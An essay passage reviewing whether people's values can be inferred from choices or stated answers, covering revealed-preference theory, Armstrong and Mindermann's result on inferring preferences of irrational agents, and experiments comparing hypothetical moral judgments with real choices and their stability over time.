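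Afriat's assumption that more is better makes no sense here, since someone whose ideal answer is 6 would not be happier with 9. Seror assumes instead that utility is concave and that no pair of answers gives more utility than the respondent's ideal pair. These assumptions alone would fit any data, because the respondent could be indifferent between all answers. So Seror adds that at each choice, utility must rise in the direction of the ideal answer on each question. Every round then limits where the ideal can be. After the choice of 7 and 3 in the example, the ideal answers must be either at least 7 and at least 3, or at most 7 and at most 3. A round that counts from another corner gives a different pair of regions, and the ideal must lie where the regions from all rounds overlap.

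Seror tried this on 469 people in France in June 2024, just after the European Parliament election. They rated how far policies should support disadvantaged groups and how far they should support groups that contribute to the economy. They answered freely first, then in 19 constrained rounds. On average, a single ideal point could account for 82% of a person's choices, or about 15 of the 19. For the median respondent, the best-fitting ideal points covered less than 1% of all possible pairs of answers.

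These figures suggest that many people had something definite in mind, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Seror simulated respondents who chose at random, and none was perfectly consistent. But the average real respondent wasn't either, so the simulation doesn't show how far 82% is above chance. For 35% of respondents, the best-fitting ideal points fell into separate regions, so quite different opinions explained their choices equally well. Seror did not pay people for their answers, because there is no correct opinion to reward and paying for consistency would have encouraged what the survey was measuring. Seror acknowledges that a low score could therefore come from confusion or lack of effort as well as from a muddled opinion.

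The order of the questions also affected the results. When the question about disadvantaged groups came first, people's free answers on supporting economic contributors were about 0.5 points lower. The ideal answers that Seror estimated from the constrained rounds were only about 0.3 points lower, and both differences were borderline significant. There was clearer evidence that the relative importance of the first question rose, by 8 percentage points. So the method may partly separate what people think from how much it matters to them, but how much it matters seems to depend on which question they see first, which one would not expect of a stable value.

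A priced survey could ask Anna to trade the number of strangers saved against her own risk of dying. Twenty such answers would be much more informative than one yes, because they could contradict each other. If they didn't, the interviewer would know that she had a coherent opinion that afternoon, but not whether it was sincere. Someone who wants to look generous can be perfectly consistent by choosing the most generous answer available in every round. She would give up nothing by doing so, since the "prices" only limit which numbers she can enter.

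### Sen's two apples

Consistency would not be enough to infer a person's values even if the choices were real. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) describes two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, then complains that it is unfair when he takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken, and he says the small one. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one.

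The first boy's answer is a hypothetical choice, and the second boy treats it as a revealed preference for small apples. Sen thinks the first boy's anger points to another explanation, and he distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Sympathy means that other people's welfare affects one's own, while commitment means acting because one thinks it is right, whether or not one's own welfare is affected. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example of torture. It is sympathy if hearing about torture makes you sick, and commitment if you feel no worse off but think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he would have enjoyed seeing his friend with the large one, but he wanted the large one himself and would have taken the small one anyway.

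Sen objects that much of economics treats what people choose as the same as what is good for them, even though commitment separates the two. In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he complains that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to represent the person's interests, welfare, view of what should be done and actual choices. Someone with no use for these distinctions, Sen writes, "must be a bit of a fool." *Rational Fools* proposes a richer structure that includes rankings of rankings. Anna could then rank living above saving the strangers, but also think it would be better if she ranked them the other way round.

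The boy's motive is unclear from the story. Peacock discusses an interpretation in which the boy is following a norm, and explains why Geoffrey Brennan doubts that the example shows commitment. But norms create a difficulty for the axioms whatever we call them. Suppose the boy has a rule never to take the largest apple. Offered a small and a medium one, he takes the small. Offered a small, a medium and a large one, he takes the medium. He has chosen small over medium and medium over small, which violates the weak axiom, although anyone who knows his rule can predict his choices.

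An economist can answer that the boy was choosing between different things. "The medium apple when there is a larger one" is not the same option as "the medium apple when it is the largest", so describing the options that way removes the contradiction. This is often reasonable. Beck discusses an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which someone consistently follows her reasons by drinking coffee one day because she likes the taste and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. But the more circumstances an economist includes in the options, the fewer contradictions there can be. If every option included its date, no two choices would contradict each other, including those Anna made on her two shopping trips.

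The best defence of the revealed-preference approach is that it makes no claim about motives. On this view, saying that the boy prefers the small apple just means that he would take it when the large one is there, and the economist uses such patterns to predict what he will do next. A standard objection is that we cannot infer even this much from behaviour without knowing what people believe. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado, anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's later choices badly. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that the economist needs to know how a person sees the options, but argues that a preference between those options can still be a pattern of behaviour. Another objection is that a pattern of choices cannot explain the choices in it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*,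 replies that an explanation can work by unifying many facts, without naming a cause.

By contrast, Dietrich and List (2016) argue in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that preferences are real states that scientists infer from what they can observe, as physicists infer electrons. Beck agrees that preferences are more than patterns of choice, and argues that economists who accept this can still leave the study of how the mind works to psychologists.

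The defence seems good enough for predicting how much coffee people will buy, but it doesn't help with Anna. If a preference is a pattern in what someone chooses, then her yes belongs to a pattern in what she says at dinner, and there is no pattern of choices between her own life and ten others. The defence also leaves out motives, so we can't use it to determine whether she values the strangers' lives for their own sake.

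### What she wants and how badly she pursues it

Afriat's theorem assumes that people always choose the best option they can afford. If they sometimes don't, an observer has to infer both what they want and how well they pursue it from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot separate the two from behaviour alone.

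A policy, written π, is a complete description of what a person would do in every situation. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number according to how much the person wants it. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and represents all the person's skill, biases and weaknesses. An explanation of the person is a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π. The observer sees only π. For any reward function, some planner produces π from it, so knowing everything the person would ever do does not rule out any account of what they want.

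A natural explanation of why Anna takes the lift when she says she would rather take the stairs is that she wants to be fit but is lazy before nine. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct three others for any policy:

- A perfect maximiser. Give the lift a reward of 1 and the stairs 0, and let Anna always choose the action with the highest reward. She takes the lift.
- A perfect minimiser of the opposite reward. Give the lift −1 and the stairs 0, and let her always choose the action with the lowest reward. She takes the lift, and every morning she does exactly what she least wants to do.
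- A fixed rule with no reward. Everything is worth 0 to her, and she takes the lift because that is what she does.

Three explanations fit Anna's behaviour perfectly, and would do so in any building. She may be choosing what best satisfies her preferences, choosing what least satisfies them, or following a fixed rule regardless of preference. A helpful robot would need to know which is right. It should hold the lift door in the first case and block it in the second, while in the third it makes no difference what the robot does. Watching Anna in more situations won't help, because the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

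Scientists usually choose the simplest explanation that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Suppose the shortest program for Anna's policy has length K. For any pair (p, R), applying p to R produces the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than K. Each of the three strange pairs needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, such as "always do this, and want nothing", so all three are close to the minimum. The sensible pair also has to specify her biases: how lazy she is, at what time of day, and why her laziness affects the stairs but not the dentist. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect it to be longer.

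We can also reverse every reward in the sensible pair and have the planner reverse them back before it acts. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is longer by little more than two minus signs. So even someone who had found the right explanation could hardly use simplicity to choose between it and one in which Anna wants the opposite of everything she seems to want.

One objection is that the same argument would imply that Occam's razor is useless in physics, which nobody believes. Physicists divide the history of the universe into starting conditions and laws, and they could also choose silly divisions, such as empty starting conditions and a "law" that lists everything that happens. But physicists can make a lot of progress by predicting events, whereas the explanations of Anna all make the same predictions, even about situations she will never be in. They differ only over what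 would count as helping her.

A better reply is that the sensible explanation might also be the simplest. Anna's behaviour comes from a brain that has desires and weaknesses, so the shortest program for her policy may well have to describe them. The three strange pairs would then contain the sensible one plus some extra code. Armstrong and Mindermann have not ruled this out. They prove that the strange pairs are close to the minimum length, but they only conjecture, from informal arguments, that the sensible pair is not. This reply is weaker against the reversed pair. Simplicity might favour the sensible explanation over it, but only by a few symbols, and a different programming language can reverse a difference that small.

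If we ask Anna, she will say that she wishes she took the stairs. But saying so is also an action, and the maximiser's reward function can give her 1 for it, just as it gives her 1 for taking the lift. Her remark is evidence about her wants only if we assume that she knows them and reports them honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's assessments of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

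Yet people judge each other's wants and weaknesses all the time, and often agree. Nobody who knows Anna, for example, thinks she is a perfect minimiser. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient.

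Assuming that people choose the best option they can afford would be enough to infer shoppers' preferences from their purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this assumption as often acceptable, but note that people who fail to reach a goal they could have reached did not necessarily want to fail. One could instead assume that calm judgements count for more than frightened ones. A learner built on that assumption would treat multifoliaterose's acceptance of a new heart as a mistake, while one built to give more weight to choices made when the stakes are real would treat his earlier resolve to refuse as the mistake. Both learners could predict everything he would say and do, so observing him further would not reveal which assumption was wrong.

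## Experiments comparing hypothetical answers with real choices

The two learners disagree about whether multifoliaterose's resolve or his later acceptance of a heart would be the mistake. Experiments can show how often people's answers differ from their choices, but they can't settle which is the mistake. Researchers have tested whether a person's hypothetical answers are consistent with each other, and whether they match what people do when the choice is real. An answer can pass one test and fail the other. For example, Anna might say every time that she would give half of any prize to charity, and then keep every prize she wins.

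### Twenty-one ways to end a war

The standard trolley problem offers only two options, letting a runaway trolley kill five people or diverting it onto a track where it will kill one. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, wrote a dilemma that also allows compromises. One country is certain to win a war but can choose how. If it fights only the opposing army, 6 million soldiers will die. If it kills 4 million civilians by bombing, the enemy will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. It can also choose options in between, where every four civilians killed save about six soldiers. The team asked 1,745 American adults which combination felt morally right.

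Each person answered 21 versions. The number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Varying these numbers made it possible to apply GARP, which tests whether choices imply circular preferences, to lives instead of groceries.

Suppose a respondent can choose how many civilians to kill to save soldiers. In one version, killing all 3 million civilians would save 6 million soldiers. She kills 1 million, so 2 million civilians and 2 million soldiers survive, and turns down the option of saving all 6 million soldiers and no civilians. In another version, killing all 4 million civilians would save only 5 million soldiers. She kills all 4 million, although she could have spared 2 million civilians and still saved about 2.5 million soldiers. She killed a third of the civilians when each death saved two soldiers, but all of them when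 each death saved only 1.25. If she thinks it better for more people to live, no single ranking of the outcomes explains both answers.

A respondent could commit up to 152 such violations, and simulated respondents who answered at random typically committed 61. When neither the soldiers nor the civilians had wanted the war, 71% of the real respondents committed none. Some of them had chosen the same extreme every time, which makes violations easy to avoid, but 59% of those who compromised also committed none, and 92% committed seven or fewer. Guzmán and colleagues also simulated respondents by drawing each answer at random from the real answers to that version. On average, these simulated respondents reacted to the cost of saving lives just as the real sample did, but their answers were not based on a single ranking, and they typically committed 45 violations. So most of the real respondents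 were doing more than reacting sensibly to each question separately.

The team argues that they cannot have done this by conscious reasoning, since they would have had to keep track of as many as 435 comparisons. But there is an easy rule that gives consistent compromises: always kill half the civilians it would take to end the war at once. If C is that number and S is the number of soldiers at risk, the available options satisfy

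civilians spared / C + soldiers saved / S = 1.

The halfway point is the option with the highest product of civilians spared and soldiers saved. Anyone who follows the rule therefore chooses as if they were maximising that product, and passes GARP except for rounding errors. The rule can't explain the results as a whole, because respondents on average saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But someone who follows it can give coherent answers without having weighed anything very deeply.

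Everyone also answered the 21 versions with a different background story, in which either the soldiers had volunteered or the civilians had supported the war. On a scale where 0.5 means both groups count equally, the average weight on civilians was 0.61 when nobody was willing, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. Of the respondents, 69% never gave a group more protection in the story where its members were willing.

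Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind builds a temporary ranking for each dilemma and then discards it. The change in answers between stories is weak evidence for this, because the facts changed too. Someone who has always believed that volunteers have accepted a risk that conscripts have not would answer the two stories differently without any change in values. Testing whether a ranking is temporary would require asking the same people about the same story again later.

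The respondents were also judging what felt right for countries they didn't belong to, at no risk to themselves. Their answers are evidence of what they thought they should do, but little evidence of what they would do.

### Paying to spare someone pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, compared hypothetical answers with real choices. They gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each and told them that another volunteer was about to receive 20 electric shocks. Before each shock, participants could pay up to £1 to weaken it, or the full £1 to cancel it. They then watched the result on video. At the end, each participant pressed a button that multiplied their remaining money by a random number of up to ten, so someone who paid nothing could leave with up to £200. Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said what they would do.

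People who imagined the choice kept £1.53 on average, while those who faced it kept £12.52. Everyone who faced the real choice kept some money. The team had asked 88 other people to predict the result, and 74% expected participants to do less harm when the choice was real.

The difference is striking, but the two groups didn't answer quite the same question. The written version asked whether people would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep the money at the other person's expense. The average amount kept, £1.53, and the spread around it match the result if 24 of the 26 gave up everything and two kept everything. The real participants could choose a different amount for each shock, such as 40p for one and 30p for the next, and they spent £7.48 on average, or about 37p a shock. Someone forced to choose between all and nothing might honestly give up all £20 but compromise if allowed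 to, as most people did in the war dilemma.

FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the hypothetical version more like the real one in three steps. They gave 63 people a longer description, and had 18 people work through 20 imaginary rounds on a computer. Another 15 went through almost the whole procedure, meeting the other volunteer and feeling a mild sample shock, but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. The amount people kept rose at each step, and the last group did not differ detectably from the group making real choices. With groups of only 15 and 20 people, a difference of £2 or £3 could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the amount kept had moved most of the way from £1.53 to £12.52 with nothing at stake. Much of the original gap therefore came from how little the short description told people, or how few options it gave them.

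An interviewer could use this with Anna by describing the cold water and the people on the bank and letting her choose how much risk to take, instead of asking in one sentence whether she would die for ten strangers. However, he could not give her a mild sample of dying.

Participants in the real version didn't know that the other volunteer was working with the experimenters, or that the videos showed shocks recorded earlier. Anyone who guessed would have had no reason to pay. The team excluded four people who expressed serious doubts. The others averaged 1.85 on a scale from 1 (complete belief) to 8 (no belief), and the 15 firmest believers still kept £11.75. Disbelief therefore probably doesn't explain the result, though this evidence relies on what people said they believed. The two versions were also presented differently. The team recruited participants in the real version for a study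 of economic decisions, while the written version described a psychology experiment. People who think they are in an economics study may be more inclined to protect their money.

### Five mice and one

People answering a hypothetical question can easily underestimate how tempting it would be to let someone else suffer for £200. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) describes an experiment without that temptation. One at a time, 192 students at Ghent University entered a room with two cages connected to a shock machine. An experimenter told each student that in 20 seconds the five mice in one cage would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse in the other cage. Another 83 students read about the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

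Among the students who imagined the dilemma, 34% said they would leave the five mice to be shocked, but only 16% of those who faced the real choice did so. The students had nothing to gain from either option, and neither is obviously kinder, so gaps between answers and actions don't always come from people claiming to be less selfish than they are. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge situations they have never been in, and that they may also use hypothetical answers to signal virtue, for instance by refusing to hurt an innocent animal.

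The machine never delivered a shock. Afterwards, the students said they had been 55% sure on average that it wouldn't, although hindsight may have raised that figure. The team notes that most of them had felt very uncomfortable and that the results were the same without the most sceptical students. But a student who thinks the machine may well be fake can feel uncomfortable and still find it easier to press the button. If she objects to causing harm herself, doubt about whether she will cause any weakens that objection. This could explain part of the difference between 16% and 34%, although the results also held when the team adjusted for each student's level of doubt.

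One to two weeks before entering the room, the students had rated ten hypothetical dilemmas online. Bostyn and colleagues found that a preference for sacrificing one to save several predicted what the second group said about the mice (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 would mean no connection). The odds ratio for what the first group did was 1.35, which could easily be chance. They concluded that such answers are of little use for predicting behaviour.

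This conclusion went too far, because a clear result in one group and an unclear one in another does not show that the groups differ. In *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, Evans and Brandt (2019) tested directly whether the two connections differed in strength and found no significant difference. Replying in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the criticism and added that their own study was far too small for that test. Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data by subtracting each student's rating of doing nothing from their rating of acting, and found an odds ratio of 1.56 for the real choice, just short of statistical significance. The mouse experiment is therefore compatible with either no connection or a modest one between a person's answers and actions.

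Plunkett and Greene also argue that trolley problems are meant to reveal how moral thinking works, not to predict what an individual will do. Researchers compare cases such as diverting a trolley with a switch, which most people approve of, and pushing a man in front of it, which most people do not. Criticising these problems for failing to predict behaviour would be like criticising an optical illusion for failing to measure eyesight. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't help an interviewer who wants to know what Anna values.

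### Two people and one

In a later experiment, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) told 794 people across two studies that two human volunteers would receive a painful shock unless the participant redirected it to a third. The volunteers were working with the researchers, but the shocks and the pain were real. Bostyn writes in Psyche that participants who wanted to redirect the shock could walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder.

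Participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier. The research article reports that their answers "moderately predict" what they did, while in Psyche Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Either way, this is stronger evidence that answers carry some information about actions than the mouse experiment provides, because the sample was four times as large and there were no fake shocks for participants to detect. Whether participants stood close to the victim or acted from a distance had no significant effect. That is surprising given how differently people judge the switch and the push, although the comparison is loose because a push uses the man's body to stop the trolley and kills him.

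The researchers gave the participants the same choice again after the volunteers had received the first shocks, and about a third switched. According to Bostyn, the first decision did not predict the second. Two thirds of people could still repeat their choice because one option is popular. For example, if four in five people redirect the shock each time, whatever they did before, then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% will make the same choice twice.

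Most of those who switched wanted to share out the pain more fairly. They may have applied the same value in both rounds, because someone who cares about fairness faces a different choice after watching two people suffer. An observer who recorded only whether they redirected the shock would conclude that their values had changed. Other participants thought that pain was easier to bear in company, so it was worse to shock the person sitting alone. Reading about a trolley may not have brought that reason to mind. People's answers and actions can therefore differ even when their values are the same, because they notice different things in the two situations.

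### Biased answers that still predict

Hypothetical bias is the average difference between hypothetical answers and choices with real consequences. Suppose Anna says she would give £40 to a flood appeal, Ben says £20 and Carla says £10, but when the collector comes they give £20, £10 and £5. The bias is large, but anyone who knows about it can halve the next person's answer and get a good prediction. If they instead give £10, £20 and £40, the average is the same as in their answers, so there is no bias, but ranking the three people by their answers would put them in reverse order.

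FeldmanHall and colleagues could only measure the bias in hypothetical answers, because one group imagined the choice and another group made it. To find out whether people's answers predict their actions, researchers have to compare the same people's answers and actions, as in the shock experiments in Ghent.

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, compared people's answers to hypothetical trolley problems about human lives with real choices they made four to five years later. In the later online experiment, 301 people saw pictures of trolley tracks with money bags on them, each bag standing for another participant's $1 bonus. They could let the trolley destroy the bags on the main track or divert it to the side track. Dickinson chose one scenario at random to count for real, and the decision-maker's own dollar was always safe. People who had saved the greater number of lives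 whenever the numbers differed were 13 percentage points more likely to save the greater number of bonuses every time.

That result is impressive given the gap of several years and the switch from lives to dollars, but it may partly reflect how carefully people read. Some of the scenarios had bags on only one track, so they posed no dilemma, and a person who got those wrong may not have been paying attention. People who read carefully one year probably still do a few years later. When Dickinson counted only scenarios with something to lose on both tracks, the estimate fell to 7 points and the evidence became weak. Darker personality traits, such as a tendency to manipulate others, predicted more harmful choices in the hypothetical problems but not when real money was at stake.

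To measure the bias properly, a researcher also has to hold everything else constant. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) dispute the claim that the mouse experiment was the first of its kind, citing earlier work in which participants decided whether real donated meals should be taken from five children in a Ugandan orphanage or from one. According to *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, more people acted to help the five children than said they would act in a standard trolley problem. The mouse experiment found a difference in the same direction. However, the orphanage choice involved hungry children losing meals rather than railway workers losing their lives, so the difference may not have arisen because the choice was real.

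These experiments suggest why the gap between hypothetical answers and real choices should be wide for some questions and narrow for others. If Anna is asked whether she would rather have £50 today or £60 in a month, neither answer makes her look good, and she has made similar choices with her own savings. If she is asked how much of the £50 she would give to a stranger, she can look generous without giving up any money. Unpaid questions should therefore measure patience better than generosity. The gap should also shrink when the question describes the situation in detail and offers the same range of options as the real choice, as it did in Cambridge. The wish to look good may not explain every gap, though, since one also appeared in the experiment with mice, where nobody had anything to gain.

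Anna's question does badly on every criterion. She gives up nothing by saying yes, a yes sounds noble, she has never done anything similar, and the question is one sentence long.

### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

A few people have already made a choice similar to Anna's by giving a kidney to a stranger. They underwent an operation, permanently lost an organ and accepted a small risk of dying. Researchers can start with these donors, ask them hypothetical questions, such as how much money they would share with someone they hardly know, and compare their answers with other people's.

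If kidney donors said they would share more than other people, this would suggest that small hypothetical choices and a large real one reflect the same concern for others. But they would be answering after the operation, and donating may have affected their answers. Donors have a reputation to live up to, including in their own eyes, and may have become more generous through meeting the recipient or being praised. Hospitals also screen donors, so only people healthy and persistent enough to get through the process become donors. Researchers can match donors with other people by age or income, but not by traits they haven't thought to measure.

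It would be better to compare donors with volunteers whom doctors turned down for a reason such as an unusual artery, because both groups were willing to donate but only one had the operation. If the donors still gave more generous answers, the experience of donating would probably be the reason. Better still, researchers could question people in advance and see who later donates, though this would take a long time and require a great many people.

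A second difficulty is that an answer can be common among people who make a choice and still be a poor predictor of that choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 people in a million donate a kidney to a stranger, and that 90% of donors say they would share money with a distant person, compared with 30% of everyone else. In a city of a million people, 9 donors and about 300,000 others would say yes. The answer is three times as common among donors, but only about one in 33,000 people who give it is a donor. A psychologist who studied only donors might overestimate how well the question identifies them. The other 300,000 may still have answered sincerely, since many of them may care about strangers but never have thought of donating a kidney.

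### From milder choices to death

No experimenter can let Anna die to test her answer, so any conclusion about it has to be extrapolated from milder choices. Most of the choices in these experiments also differ from hers in kind, because the participants decided which mice, people or bonuses should bear a loss while they themselves were safe. Only the participants in Cambridge had to give up something of their own to protect somebody else, and they were much less willing to do so than hypothetical answers suggested, which is a reason to doubt Anna's yes.

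*The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* gives two reasons for doubting that extreme cases work like ordinary ones. Mental habits that serve people well in everyday life may work badly in unfamiliar situations, and strange questions may prompt ways of thinking that people don't normally use. But it also cites work by Gold and colleagues in which people judged hypothetical cases about losing a job, income or property much as they judged cases about death, which makes it more plausible that people use the same moral thinking in both. All of these answers were hypothetical, though, so they don't show that the difference between what people say and what they do is the same size in both kinds of case.

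The extrapolation would be more reasonable if researchers had tested it on smaller sacrifices first. They could ask people what they would give up for a stranger, then offer them real chances to give an hour or a week's wages, endure a day of pain, or donate bone marrow. If the gap between answers and actions stayed the same or changed steadily as the sacrifices grew, researchers could use the smaller sacrifices to predict the gap at the next level before testing it. Several successful predictions would give some support for extrapolating one level beyond what anyone can test. They would support a prediction about a small risk of death much better than one about certain death, because people who donate bone marrow or take a small risk expect to be alive afterwards and can enjoy having helped.

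People's reasons for making the smaller sacrifices would also matter. Anna might give a stranger an hour because she cares what happens to him, or because she likes to be thought kind. Both motives could lead to the same choices until helping required a bigger sacrifice than a good reputation was worth to her. If that sacrifice was bigger than any researchers could ask her to make, every prediction they could test might be right, and the one about dying for ten strangers could still be wrong.

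## Whether people give the same answer when asked again

An interviewer can't check Anna's yes against a real choice, but he can ask her again next month. Suppose she then says no, although she has learned nothing relevant. She may have a stable value that one of her answers misreported, because she was tired, misread the question or found it hard to decide. That is noise. Her value may instead have changed gradually, as the Russian's did, which is drift. Or she may never have ranked her own life against ten others, and constructed an answer each time from whatever came to mind. (Nothing follows from either answer, so this isn't the kind of reversal that happens because an outcome has drawn near.)

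When someone gives a different answer the second time, the interviewer needs to know why. If the difference was noise, asking more often will reveal her value. If her values drifted, both answers were right when she gave them, and the later one is the better guide to what she wants now. If she constructed each answer when asked, she had no existing ranking for further questions to uncover.

### How much disagreement noise can produce

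Suppose Anna answers the same two-option question twice. Her value is stable, but she misreports it 10% of the time, and her errors are independent. Her answers match if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. She therefore changes her answer 18% of the time even though her value stays the same. If everyone in a group answered this way, about 18% would switch, and an observer might wrongly conclude that their values had changed.

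Noise of this kind produces the same agreement after a day as after a year, whereas drift produces less agreement as the gap grows. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose drift means a 5% chance each month that Anna's ranking flips, in either direction. Her answers would then agree this often:

| Time between answers | Noise only | Drift only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sitting | 82% | 100% | 82% |
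| 1 month | 82% | 95% | 79% |
| 6 months | 82% | 77% | 67% |
| 12 months | 82% | 64% | 59% |

A researcher can estimate the noise in people's answers by asking the same question twice in one sitting, then measure how much further agreement falls over longer gaps. But people may repeat an answer because they remember giving it or are still in the same mood. Both raise agreement over short gaps, so agreement can fall with time even if nobody's values change.

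A third answer also helps separate noise from drift. If noise is the only cause of changed answers, and yes and no are equally common, someone who said yes and then no is as likely to have misreported the first time as the second. Their third answer therefore has a 50% chance of differing from the second. If each answer has a 10% chance of being misreported, someone who gave the same answer twice will change only about 11% of the time. If drift is the only cause, people who have just changed are no more likely than anyone else to change again.

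Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all in Britain, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas. The same people judged the dilemmas again about a week later, and 241 of them did so a third time. The characters' names were changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise. Between the first two rounds, 14% of judgments crossed from one side of the scale to the other. For people who had reversed a judgment, the odds of reversing again were almost five times as high as for others. This pattern fits noise better than lasting drift. Arguments seem to have persuaded few people, since only 19% of the reversals came from those who reported changing their minds after thought or discussion.

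The reversals were spread across many people rather than concentrated in a few. If every judgment had a 14% chance of reversing, regardless of who made it, 40% of people would reverse none of their six judgments, 40% would reverse one, and 20% would reverse more. The actual figures were 46%, 33% and 21%. The reversals were also large, averaging 3.6 points on a seven-point scale, whereas someone who was nearly undecided would usually move only a point or two. So many people must have gone from a fairly clear opinion to a fairly clear opposite one, perhaps because they misread the dilemma or a different consideration came to mind.

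### Choosing who gets a kidney

Noise and drift might be easier to separate if researchers could track the reasons behind people's answers. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to do this by asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as their number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain, their past violent crimes and their time on the waiting list. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. The researchers analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. About a thousand others started the study but were not included in the analysis, and those who dropped out may well have answered less carefully.

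Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled. In the easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest the features split four to four. On average, people departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. This measure overstates how consistent people are, because someone who saw a pair six times and tossed a coin each time would still, on average, give their more frequent answer 66% of the time. A score of 80% is therefore weaker evidence of consistency than it seems.

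People were less consistent when a pair was a close call by their own standards and when they took more features into account. They were also somewhat less consistent when they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues argue from this that the changes in people's answers are more than random noise. But a person with fixed values would also make more random mistakes about close calls, just as someone judging weights by hand makes more mistakes when the weights are nearly equal.

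To look for changes in how people decided, the team fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, which predicts a choice from a weighted sum of the differences between the patients. If Anna cares most about years of life on Monday and about waiting time on Friday, her two models will often predict different choices for new patients. The team used each person's models to predict choices for 10,000 random pairs and measured how far the predictions agreed beyond chance. Agreement was lower between sessions that were further apart, as expected if people's ways of deciding drift, but the correlation was only −0.12.

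Keswani and colleagues then divided people at the median on both measures. This gave 147 people with steady answers and steady models, 153 who were unsteady on both, and about 50 in each of the mixed groups. People with steady answers increasingly relied on the feature that mattered most to them. Those with unsteady answers but steady models used many features throughout and hardly changed. The weights on the features shifted most in the group that was unsteady on both. The team suggests that these people may have treated each case separately or answered partly at random.

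The evidence that this last group's values shifted is weak. The team measured the shift by adding up the changes from one session to the next, so the total could only grow, and it would grow quickly for anyone who answered at random. The repeated pairs allowed a more direct test, comparing agreement within a session to agreement between sessions, but the team doesn't report it.

Even a real change in the weights can be hard to interpret. Someone who comes to rely on one feature may have worked out what matters to them, or may be tired. Keswani and colleagues think that an AI system should follow the first kind of change and perhaps ignore the second. They think choices alone can't distinguish the two, so researchers should also ask people for their reasons. But the reasons people report can be inaccurate. The people with the steadiest answers relied on few features, yet reported that many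 had influenced them.

The team also trained models to predict the answers. It trained two kinds of small neural network on one person's answers at a time, and GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's pooled answers. For one of the individual networks, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. For GPT-2, which made more errors in every group, the difference was 5 points. Noise could explain these differences, because no model can predict a random slip. The team found better evidence of drift by training the networks on one session and testing them on later ones. In the unsteady group, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four comparisons. For networks trained on the first session, the error rate rose a few points from about 24%. This could mean that people's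 values changed after training, or that people became bored and answered more carelessly.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers covered fewer people but more sessions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked similar questions in ten sessions over two weeks, and analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. In the second study, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time for three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time for three that divided opinion. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time for all six pairs. Accidental choices can't explain much of this, because people were asked to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause either, because people took longer over their unusual answers, averaging nearly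 14 seconds instead of 9 for one pair.

Boerstler and colleagues had also compared models from different sessions, but they checked how often the models would agree if people were perfectly consistent. A model fitted to only 60 answers is never quite right, so even then two models of the same person would disagree a little. The researchers simulated people who always followed one fixed rule, and their models agreed 89% of the time. Real people's models agreed only 80% of the time, which the researchers took as evidence that people change how they decide. However, the simulated people never made mistakes, and real people with fixed values who sometimes made mistakes would also have scored below 89%. The check would need simulated people who sometimes make mistakes too.

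The models of two different people agreed 73% of the time, only slightly less than the models of a single person's different sessions. The difference would probably have been larger in a fairer comparison, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the single-person models used one session each and were therefore less accurate.

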